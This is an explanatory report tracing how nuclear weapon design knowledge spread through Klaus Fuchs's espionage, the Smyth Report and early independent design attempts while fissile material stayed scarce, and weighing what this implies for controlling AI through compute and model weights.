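# How nuclear weapon design knowledge spread while fissile material stayed controlled, and what this means for governing AI

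## What a nuclear weapon requires: information, material and skill

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from a chain reaction, in which atoms of uranium or plutonium split and cause others to split. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in secret during the Second World War, tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. It tried, with little success, to stop other countries from learning how to make them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the wartime project, passed the design to the Soviet Union. In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, printed an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan and his network sold drawings and equipment to other governments.

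Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than the knowledge of how to design them. Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

Researchers who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear history for lessons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The lesson for AI depends on why nuclear weapons stayed rare after the knowledge spread, and explaining that requires first describing what goes into a weapon.

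### Fissile material and how states get it

Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), an extract from a 1998 guide to proliferation, divides building a nuclear weapon from scratch into five tasks: designing it, obtaining the fissile material, obtaining the other parts, checking that everything works, and assembling a weapon that a military can deliver. According to the extract, most states could design an early type of atomic bomb, and American college students have produced plausible designs from unclassified sources. It describes the fissile material as the "major technical barrier".

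A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Mines supply only natural uranium, which is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, a form that cannot sustain a weapon's chain reaction. Uranium-235, the useful form, makes up less than one per cent.

Enrichment raises that share. The two forms are the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by a very small difference in mass. Each step splits the uranium into two streams, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer, and the plant repeats the step many times. Nearly all plants today use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that work in large groups. Modest enrichment produces fuel for power stations, and taking the same process further produces material for weapons, so a plant can alarm neighbouring countries even if it has only ever made fuel.

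Plutonium for weapons is made in reactors, where some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium. The fuel comes out intensely radioactive, and plutonium makes up only about one per cent of it, or less. Reprocessing separates that plutonium from the rest of the fuel. This can be done chemically because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation forces workers to operate remotely and behind heavy shielding.

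Both routes require industrial plants, which few countries have. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter lists significant enrichment plants in 14 states and significant reprocessing plants in ten, and some of those plants are idle. Japan has plenty of money and engineers, but it began building its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027.

### What "the secret of the bomb" runs together

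The old phrase "the secret of the bomb" covers at least four things, although it suggests a single one that a country either has or lacks. Attempts to control these things have very different results.

Design information is written or drawn knowledge of how a weapon is arranged and why it works. Production information is written or drawn knowledge of how to make fissile material, and centrifuge drawings are the standard example. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and can't get from documents, such as a machinist's feel for a difficult metal. The fissile material itself is a physical substance rather than a form of knowledge.

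US atomic energy law applies the same secrecy rules to information about weapon design and information about producing fissile material. Both are Restricted Data, a category whose legal definition, quoted in Muth's *Open-Source Nukes*, separately lists the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of "special nuclear material", which is roughly what this report calls fissile material. Under the doctrine lawyers call "born secret", such information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

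| | Can someone copy it? | Can anyone count it? | Can a government seize it? | Does use consume it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design information | Yes, cheaply | No | One copy, but never with certainty the last | No |
| Production information | Yes, cheaply | No | One copy, but never with certainty the last | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Slowly, by training people | Roughly, by counting the people | Only by holding the people | No, though it fades without practice |
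| Fissile material | No; a plant has to make more | Yes, by weight, with some error | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs from the others, as public figures show. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), puts the world's stock at the start of 2025 at about 1,810 tonnes, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Nobody could give a comparable figure for copies of a bomb design. These totals are still estimates, and some of the figures behind them are imprecise. Kristensen and Korda's appendix gives a margin of error for Russia's military plutonium of eight tonnes either way, which is more than France's entire military stock.

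Using fissile material also consumes it. The same appendix lowers its estimate of North Korea's plutonium to account for the country's six nuclear tests. The United States dilutes some of its highly enriched uranium so that it is no longer suitable for weapons. Governments can also capture material or bomb the plants that make it, but an air raid cannot eliminate a weapon design. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026, and the state of the enrichment plants there is now uncertain.

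Production information, such as a centrifuge drawing, is as easy to copy as a bomb design. The need for fissile material remains a barrier after a bomb design leaks, but a leaked centrifuge drawing weakens that barrier by helping its owner make the material.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest of the four to observe, because it tends to show only when it is missing. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Iraq, which worked for several years on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, suffered considerable setbacks and had not succeeded by the Gulf War of 1991. A shortage of skill could explain this, but so could a shortage of equipment or good drawings, and the example alone is not enough to tell which.

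### The nine nuclear-armed states

The first-test dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Israel has no acknowledged test, so the date given for it is not a first-test date.

| State | First nuclear test |
|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 |
| France | 13 February 1960 |
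| China | 16 October 1964 |
| Israel | No acknowledged test; presumed to have had its first devices in May 1967 |
| India | 18 May 1974 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 |

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The 1967 date for its first devices rests largely on the work of one historian, Avner Cohen. Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that in the crisis before the Six-Day War, Israeli teams assembled almost all their components, including a handful of nuclear cores, into improvised but working devices. When he published further research on the episode fifty years later, Space War's *Research questions whether Israel considered 1967 atomic blast* reported that the foreign ministry declined to comment and that a minister dismissed the claim that Israel had considered a demonstration explosion. The Arms Control Association notes strong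 evidence that the 1979 "Vela incident" was a nuclear explosion that Israel probably carried out with South African help, though no government has officially said so.

The list includes only states that have nuclear weapons now, so it omits South Africa, which ran a weapons programme and gave it up. No state has joined the list since 2006.

### The argument in five steps

A common reading of this history, and of what it implies for AI, goes like this:

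1. Design information escaped control.
2. Few states obtained nuclear weapons.
3. The main reason was that fissile material was hard to make and that governments could control it.
4. In AI, the thing that governments would have to control is itself information.
5. So AI governance lacks the barrier that held after the nuclear secrets were out.

Hardly anyone disputes the count in premise 2, although whether it is "few" depends on how many one expected. The count also leaves out states that could build a weapon but have not.

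Premise 1 has had defenders since before the first test. In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the bomb project warned in the Franck Report, which Muth quotes, that the bomb could not stay a secret weapon of the United States "for more than a few years", because scientists elsewhere already knew the underlying facts. The Soviet test came four years later. The dispute is over how much knowledge spread and how long secrecy delayed other countries. It takes more than a rough blueprint to produce a weapon that an army would trust, and even Muth, who wants governments to publish basic designs, accepts that some newer design work may deserve secrecy. The researchers Hatz reviews also disagree. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's early campaign for secrecy about fission had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, looking at Soviet spying on the wartime project, was more sceptical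 that secrecy could keep rivals far behind.

Sources disagree much more sharply about premise 3. Muth holds a strong version of it, in which the "natural scarcity and careful custody of fissile materials" protect the world and secrecy about design does not. He describes this as a minority position. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, credits "a robust nonproliferation regime" with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. That claim is somewhat different, since a regime includes treaties and diplomacy as well as physical control of material. Cohen's view is further from Muth's. He writes that Israel could have tested a weapon in the second half of 1966, but that its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, ruled out a test on political grounds and was still unsure whether he wanted the weapons at all. Cohen even suggests that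 Israel would have stayed without them if war had not come in 1967. Nobody can check that counterfactual, but the hesitation he documents is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on material alone.

The list of enrichment plants is also a problem for it. The Dutch plant at Almelo has more than a hundred times the estimated capacity of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta, and Germany enriches uranium on a similar scale to the Dutch, yet neither the Netherlands nor Germany has nuclear weapons. Something other than technical difficulty must explain this. It could be inspection, which would still support the "could control" half of premise 3, or the two countries may not want the bomb. But by IPFM's figures, only about 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are under international safeguards, the accounting and inspection that outside bodies, chiefly the International Atomic Energy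 Agency (IAEA), use to check that nobody diverts nuclear material. The nuclear-armed states hold almost all of the rest.

Premise 4 depends on what "the thing" means. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a file of learned numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone with access to this file can copy it and pass it on without the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Algorithmic insights, which are ways to train or run models better, can be simple enough to explain over lunch. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* concludes that AI has "no equivalent excludable input", meaning no input that its holders can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium.

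Others answer that AI does have a physical ingredient in compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares advanced chips to enrichment and reprocessing, because few actors have them and the end product requires them. Several proposals in Hatz's review build on the same comparison. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats both sides as partly right. It argues that anyone trying to automate forbidden AI research with AI would, under most plausible rules, need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so withholding either would stop them. AI Frontiers accepts that compute is the closest equivalent to fissile material but doubts that it is close enough, citing reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China.

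The conclusion, 5, is open to all of these doubts and one more. Even if fissile material was the barrier in the nuclear case and AI has no counterpart to it, the argument doesn't rule out that some other barrier might serve the same purpose. People who accept the conclusion also disagree about what to do. AI Frontiers would drop the nuclear model and rely on standards bodies like those that govern civil aviation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for withholding research ideas. It predicts that if leading groups kept their methods secret, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind.

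How long a barrier lasts may matter as much as whether it exists. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The barrier that chips provide would then weaken each year. Muth says that uranium, by contrast, does not become meaningfully easier to enrich to weapons grade. But the industry has moved from gaseous diffusion plants to centrifuges, which need far less electricity, so the nuclear barrier may have weakened too.

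## Stolen design information: Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

*The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that Lavrenti Beria had a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb by October 1945, three months after the first American test. Beria ran the Soviet secret police and had just taken charge of the Soviet bomb project, which tested its first device in August 1949. Premise 1, that design information escaped control, is almost certainly true in this case. It is less clear why the Soviets needed almost four more years after getting the plan, and how long they would have taken without it.

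### What Fuchs knew and what he passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. His superior at the University of Birmingham was Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, who had worked out with Otto Frisch in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible. Fuchs and Peierls spent their first two years together on the theory of enriching uranium, according to a University of Oxford (2020) talk. Fuchs therefore knew about making fissile material before he knew much about designing a bomb, so the first secrets he could give away were about production.

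Fuchs began spying in late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, when he approached an exiled German communist who put him in touch with Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he handed documents to an agent named Ursula Beurton in Banbury, Oxfordshire. In 1943 Britain sent him to join the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He moved on to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and passed material to Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a courier. According to a CERN Courier review of Frank Close's biography of Fuchs, this material included a full description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945.

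In September 1945 Fuchs also told Gold how fast the United States was making uranium-235 and plutonium. Those rates would not help anyone build a bomb, but they let Moscow estimate how many bombs the Americans could have. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946, took a senior post at the atomic research establishment at Harwell, and kept spying. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* describes his first meeting with a new handler, Alexander Feklisov, in a pub in 1947.

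Few people could have told the Soviet Union as much as Fuchs did. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Dean added that thousands of others knew the bomb's size and shape, but that this mattered little. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) summarised the magazine interview in which he made these remarks.

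Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Hall, the youngest scientist there, was 19 when he decided to do so. The army's security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail at the laboratory, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies. Hall used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass, so Gold's later testimony was useless against him and prosecutors never charged him. Historians still disagree about whether another Los Alamos spy, code-named Perseus, existed.

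The Soviets eventually exposed Fuchs by using their codes carelessly. American and British codebreakers had worked on Soviet messages since 1943 in a project called VENONA, and some of the messages they could read described Fuchs's meetings with Gold. Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls and by 1949 had settled on Fuchs. They could not use the messages in court without revealing that they had broken the codes, and MI5 found nothing incriminating in his mail or telephone calls. MI5 therefore turned to an interrogator, William Skardon, who spent months gaining Fuchs's confidence and confronted him in December 1949. Fuchs confessed a month later, and a court gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years.

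By then the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb, and the arrest could not take back what Fuchs had told it.

### How the Soviet programme used the material

Stolen information reached Moscow years before anyone there acted on it on a large scale. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded in the secret MAUD report that a bomb was feasible, and the report was in Moscow by October. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway gives two reasons why the Soviets did not act on it then. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years was no help. Beria also suspected a trap, because the material from his British spies seemed too good. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) adds that Stalin dismissed the early reports as a ruse to draw scarce resources away from the war.

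Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead it, read the MAUD report that autumn and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. The project still grew slowly. Shamberg counts 74 employees at Kurchatov's laboratory in April 1944, 25 of them scientists.

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 had a far larger effect than the spies' reports. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb a national priority under a special committee chaired by Beria. The decree also put him in charge of all foreign intelligence on the subject. In September the committee set up Bureau No. 2 to translate and process incoming documents, and appointed a secret police general to run it.

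Most of the project's scientists never saw those documents. The physicist Georgy Flerov was the last scientist to leave the tower before the first Soviet test. In 1989 he told a biographer of Fuchs, whose account appears in a book excerpt in Salon, that he had never seen any material from the spies and had based all his work on discussions with other Soviet scientists. He thought Kurchatov might have seen some, but said Kurchatov never mentioned it because it was dangerous to talk about anything that involved Beria.

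Beria had doubted his spies, and Shamberg writes that senior officials did not fully trust the physicists either. Because only a few people saw the stolen documents, Beria could check both. If scientists who had not read the documents reached the same results, he had more reason to believe the documents and the scientists. But this check required the scientists to repeat the work, and Wellerstein says they repeated all of it, so the documents saved less labour than one might expect from their contents.

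After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the success of the Soviet bomb. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet weapons, and his colleague Smirnov rejected this claim in *The Khariton version*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a review of Close's book by the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite, reports that when the scientists published the secret record, they agreed that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails but said it had left many questions for them to solve. A senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service largely agreed, saying in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* that Soviet physicists did most of the work. His service had more to gain from the opposite claim, so the admission carries some weight.

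The design of the first Soviet device nevertheless came from the United States. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) describe it as a "Sovietized" copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists could have tried their own design, but Flerov recalled that they expected to be killed if the test failed. A design that had already worked was therefore the obvious choice.

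### How much time the spies saved

In 1950, Dean estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Almost forty years later, Flerov first said one or two years at most, then a few months later said perhaps eighteen months or two years. Braithwaite cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. History Revealed gives two years as a conservative figure, although it is the upper limit of every other estimate here.

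Dean had reason to overstate how much time espionage saved, since he was warning Americans about the damage a well-placed spy could do. Flerov had reason to understate it, because he believed the intelligence services were taking too much credit and wanted to win some back for his colleagues. Their agreement on the range gives it only limited support, because each man knew only half of what he needed to know. Dean understood the American bomb and what Fuchs had known about it, but he had little evidence about the Soviet side. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* points out that the United States knew very little about the Soviet project's progress in the late 1940s. Flerov knew that project from within but had not read the intelligence, so he could not say which information had saved the time. Kurchatov, one of the few people in a position to compare the intelligence with the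 Soviet work, kept quiet.

Holloway, who knows the Soviet record far better than Dean could have, gave no figure in his 2018 interview. He said that the intelligence was very significant, but that the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists who could have gone ahead without it, though probably more slowly. Two of them, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had been publishing on nuclear chain reactions since 1939. Holloway also noted that any estimate is difficult because it is unclear what the Soviet leadership would have believed about the bomb in 1943, or how quickly it would have reacted in 1945, if nobody had been spying on the American project.

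Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time the stolen information saved. Because the Soviet scientists repeated the work, it is hard to tell which results they took from the documents and which they would have reached just as soon on their own. He also questions the value of design secrets, since most of the effort in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the fissile material. He says the Soviet Union had some stolen information on how to produce it, but its own people had to work out most of the process.

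American forecasts offer another rough comparison. In 1946 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Adding one or two years to that date gives 1950 or 1951, which fits the early part of the forecast. This is weak support, because the forecasters knew so little about the Soviet project that they could have been roughly right by luck.

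### What the documents could not supply

In August 1945 the Soviet Union could obtain a plan for a bomb but did not know where it would find enough uranium. Its geologists had found little in decades of searching for radioactive minerals (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). Nearly all the known deposits were in one region of Central Asia, and most of the ore was scattered and poor. The government would not pay to mine uranium until scientists found a practical use for it, which they could not do without more uranium. At the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons.

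The Soviet government reopened a mine at Taboshar, in what is now Tajikistan, during the war. Shamberg gives its target as four tons of uranium salts a year. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits. Beria persuaded the leadership that the people in charge were to blame. His secret police took over the mines and forced prisoners to work in them, but this produced no rich ore either. In the spring of 1945 the secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore, much less than the United States had.

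The Soviet Union made up part of the shortage from defeated Germany. In the spring of 1945 Beria sent teams of physicists there in the uniforms of secret police colonels. According to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, close to 40 atomic scientists made the trip, at a time when the only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. He concludes that research in Moscow must have almost stopped for about two months. Soviet leaders evidently thought that uranium, equipment and German specialists were worth the interruption.

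The Soviet teams found large amounts of uranium. An earlier group in Vienna had already collected nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal, whereas Soviet industry had produced its first kilogram only in autumn 1944. Khariton and another physicist then located about 100 tons of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt and shipped it to the Soviet Union. American troops were competing for the same material and removed 1,000 tons of oxide from territory about to become part of the Soviet zone.

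The written material was less useful. Soviet investigators captured the archive of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics in Berlin intact, which contained a complete account of the German uranium project. Oleynikov says Soviet physicists were already ahead of the German project in at least some areas.

About 200 Germans went to the Soviet Union to work on uranium and related problems, not all of them willingly. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for Soviet reactors, and received the country's highest honour after the 1949 test. Many of the others worked on uranium enrichment, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without German help, but that the help let it do so sooner.

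A lasting supply of uranium came from mines that the Soviet Union controlled after the war in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. Prospectors discovered the size of the German deposits only in 1946. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway quotes, give an idea of the labour involved:

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | More than 100,000 |
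| Construction | More than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium centre and similar sites | About 100,000 |

About half of the programme's workforce was searching for uranium or mining it. Weapon designers were only part of a group that made up about a sixth of the workforce. These figures date from two years after the first test, when the programme had grown, but they suggest that a stolen bomb design could replace only a small part of the work.

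Once it had ore, the project still had to refine it, build reactors, and separate the plutonium. The American plans could not give workers at the Moscow facility the experience they lacked. Zinaida Ershova, a chemist who had worked on refining uranium since 1942, told Fuchs's biographer about accidents and explosions there and said the scientists had not understood the dangers of radiation.

### Why a stolen design may save no time

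A simple calculation helps to explain how a complete bomb plan could be worth less than it seems. Suppose that a country works on its design and its fissile material at the same time. The design takes D years and the material takes M years. Assembly can begin only when both are ready, and takes A years. The country then has its first bomb after

max(D, M) + A years,

where max(D, M) means the longer of the two. Engineers call the longer track the critical path, because a delay on it delays everything. The numbers below are invented.

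| Case | D | M | A | Years to first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow material, nothing stolen | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Slow material, stolen design | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Slow material, stolen production information | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow material, both stolen | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Quick material, nothing stolen | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Quick material, stolen design | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When material is the slower track, the stolen design removes two years of design work but doesn't bring the bomb forward, because the designers still have to wait for the plutonium. Production information that shortens the material track by one year brings the bomb forward by a year, and adding the stolen design saves no more time. A stolen design saves time only if design was the slower track, and never more than the difference between D and M.

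The search for uranium suggests that material was the slower track for the Soviet Union. Mellor writes that the shortage of uranium stalled the bomb programme in the first years after the war. Khariton, citing Kurchatov, said that the 100 tons of captured German oxide had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That claim is second-hand, and the bomb itself may not have come a year sooner as a result. But if material was the slower track, this single shipment could have saved as much time as the lower end of Dean's estimate for Fuchs's information.

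If the Soviet designers were waiting for plutonium, the American bomb plan by itself should have saved them almost no time, yet Dean and Flerov both thought that the spies had saved at least a year or so. They may have been wrong, or the saving may have come from stolen production information, although Wellerstein thinks that the Soviet Union had to work out most of this for itself. Early reports may also have brought forward the decision to start, whose timing the calculation takes as given.

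The calculation also treats the two tracks as separate, but a stolen design can shorten M as well as D. Real projects share people between the tracks, so a physicist who does not have to explore five possible bomb designs can work on a reactor instead. A government that knows the plutonium bomb worked in New Mexico can also build plutonium plants with more confidence. This second effect was probably limited in the Soviet case because, according to Holloway, the project followed the American example and pursued every route to fissile material at once.

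### Groves's case for secrecy as delay

Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the bomb's only real secret had been that it would work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. They held, as the Franck Report had, that secrecy could not keep the underlying science from other countries. The government itself had released a general account of the project, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing.

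Wellerstein explains why this argument would not have impressed General Leslie Groves, the army officer who directed the Manhattan Project. Groves would have agreed that the underlying science was available to anyone. But a bomb programme also depended on many industrial methods and "tricks of the trade". Reinventing these would be slow and laborious for another country, and written information about them would speed up the work. Secrecy was therefore worthwhile even if it only delayed rivals and raised the cost of a bomb, which might deter some governments.

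This argument is better than the one the scientists were attacking, and the Soviet test of 1949 does not refute it. But if Fuchs and the other spies brought the bomb forward by one or two years, as estimates suggest, catching all of them in time would have preserved the American monopoly only until about 1950 or 1951. Braithwaite thinks the difference looks insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. Fuchs's biographer is less ready to dismiss it, since the United States had needed only three years to build its own bomb. Two more years could have mattered a good deal to American officials in the late 1940s, who expected to keep their monopoly for much longer.

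Raising the cost of a bomb did less to stop the Soviet Union than it might have done to stop a poorer or less determined government. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, even though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and Beria had prisoners to send to the mines.

Besides relying on secrecy, Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium and had American aircraft bomb a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project. Soviet intelligence knew about the raid and understood the reason for it.

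### Whether Fuchs helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb

For the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, design itself was a serious obstacle. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger release of energy from hydrogen fusion, and in 1946 nobody knew how to design one that would work. A stolen plan could have saved years if it had been correct.

Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired it, favoured a design later known as the Classical Super, but new calculations in 1950 showed that its assumptions were wrong. In 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the very different approach that hydrogen bombs have used ever since.

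In a secret memorandum of May 1952, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued that if the Russians had followed Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure." He thought Americans should be glad if the Russians had tried. Teller replied that the old and new ideas were closer than Bethe admitted, and that Fuchs might have passed on one principle from 1946 that later became central to the successful design. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) published an account of the memorandum in *The H-Bomb* after obtaining a partly declassified copy.

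Both men were also arguing about American politics. Teller blamed J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, for holding back work on the hydrogen bomb after the war. Wellerstein and Geist explain that if Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a useful start, Oppenheimer appeared to have squandered an American lead, but if Fuchs had passed on only a mistaken idea, Oppenheimer had been right not to support it.

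Soviet documents later supported parts of both Bethe's and Teller's positions. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist, used a presidential archive that is closed to foreign researchers, and Holloway summarised his findings in 1996. Soviet scientists first became interested in the hydrogen bomb because of intelligence from the United States. They worked on their version of the Classical Super until early 1954 without success, as Bethe had predicted. But Fuchs had passed on more than he confessed to, including the principle that Teller was worried about. Soviet scientists did not see its importance in the late 1940s, and neither did Teller until 1951. Goncharov concluded that by 1950 the two countries had equally good stocks of ideas, and that the Soviet Union owed its stock partly to spies and partly to its own physicists.

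That left open how the Soviet Union reached a design like Teller and Ulam's by 1955. Hirsch and Mathews proposed that its scientists had worked out the key idea from the radioactive debris of the first American test in 1952, and Bethe thought this likely. But Goncharov found that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in a 2008 book that a different Los Alamos spy had passed on the idea. According to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008), historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating.

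Wellerstein and Geist use newer Russian sources to explain, without assuming a further leak, how Soviet scientists reached the hydrogen bomb design that succeeded in 1955. They argue that work on an earlier Soviet design, the Sloika, was crucial in leading the scientists to it. The Sloika, named after a layered pastry, was tested in 1953, and American experts long dismissed it as a dead end.

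## Design information worked out from published science: the Nth Country Experiment

A country without a spy like Fuchs can still try to work out a bomb design for itself. The American scientists who said after the war that the bomb's only real secret was that it worked expected other countries to do so. In October 1945, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago called this fact the bomb's "greatest secret" in a statement printed in Time. They predicted that other countries could have bombs in two to five years, and the Soviet Union had one in four.

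General Groves disagreed with these scientists about the value of secrecy but agreed with them on this point. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes his 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the government's public account of the project, explained that physicists already knew before the American project began that uranium could split, that an explosive chain reaction might follow, and how one might separate uranium-235. They did not know whether any of this would produce a practical weapon. Hiroshima showed that it would, which mattered greatly to any government deciding, as Stalin's was, whether to pay for a bomb.

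Still, "only secret" is an overstatement. The Chicago statement said that the government had since revealed "the most essential secret" by publishing which lines of development to follow. Smyth added that officials had kept many other major secrets, including a problem that nearly stopped the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. The Franck Report's more modest claim, that the American lead could only be temporary, is better supported.

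### What the Smyth Report released and withheld

The War Department released Smyth's account on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Both advocates of openness and the officials responsible for secrecy supported publication. The officials thought complete silence was impossible because so many people had worked on the bomb. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Energy Department, they expected that releasing some information would make the rest easier to protect. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced prosecution under the Espionage Act.

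Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include. As Quist sets them out in *Security Classification of Information*, each piece of information had to pass three tests:

- It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
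- It had no real bearing on producing bombs, or a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Under the third test, as for Groves, secrecy was a way to gain time, but Smyth and Tolman had to guess what such a group could find out.

The rules for the Smyth Report let through a good deal of nuclear physics and very little else. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) traces the cuts through Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer. The censors removed the work on the weapon itself, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves wanted the metallurgy and chemistry out because an average scientist could not get the supplies needed to do that work. The published report has two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

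Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that the *Smyth Report* was "brilliantly misleading" because readers came away thinking that physicists had done nearly everything. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the report's purpose was to mark what people could safely say. Von Hippel has the better case about intent, because Smyth (1945) told readers in the preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the "general emphasis". The report could still mislead people who skipped the preface, and it probably did encourage the idea that a bomb was mainly a problem in physics.

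A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in January 1946, making it available to scientists who never saw the spies' documents. The translators also noticed that a later American edition had dropped a sentence about a problem in the plutonium reactors, and the deletion drew attention to the problem.

Groves soon needed a policy for the rest of the project's papers, and in November 1945 he asked Tolman to lead a committee on declassification. The committee doubted that concealing scientific information could help American security in the long term, but accepted that there were probably good reasons to control much of it if war was likely within five or ten years.

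### An early attempt in Philadelphia

In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to find out how much outsiders could add to the Smyth Report. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes them as five young faculty members and four graduate students who had spent the war working on radar and had no connection to the bomb project. They read the report alongside physics published before the war, gave a series of seminars and drafted a book from their notes. The draft contained a basic idea behind the Nagasaki bomb that the government kept classified until 1951.

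An official from the Manhattan Project's declassification office accused the Pennsylvania group of having seen secret reports. The group's leader, William Stephens, replied that one suspicious number had come from a *New York Times* quotation of the physicist Niels Bohr. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had a better objection. He thought the Pennsylvania physicists could mix with former Los Alamos staff, try out their guesses and learn from the staff's reactions which ones were right.

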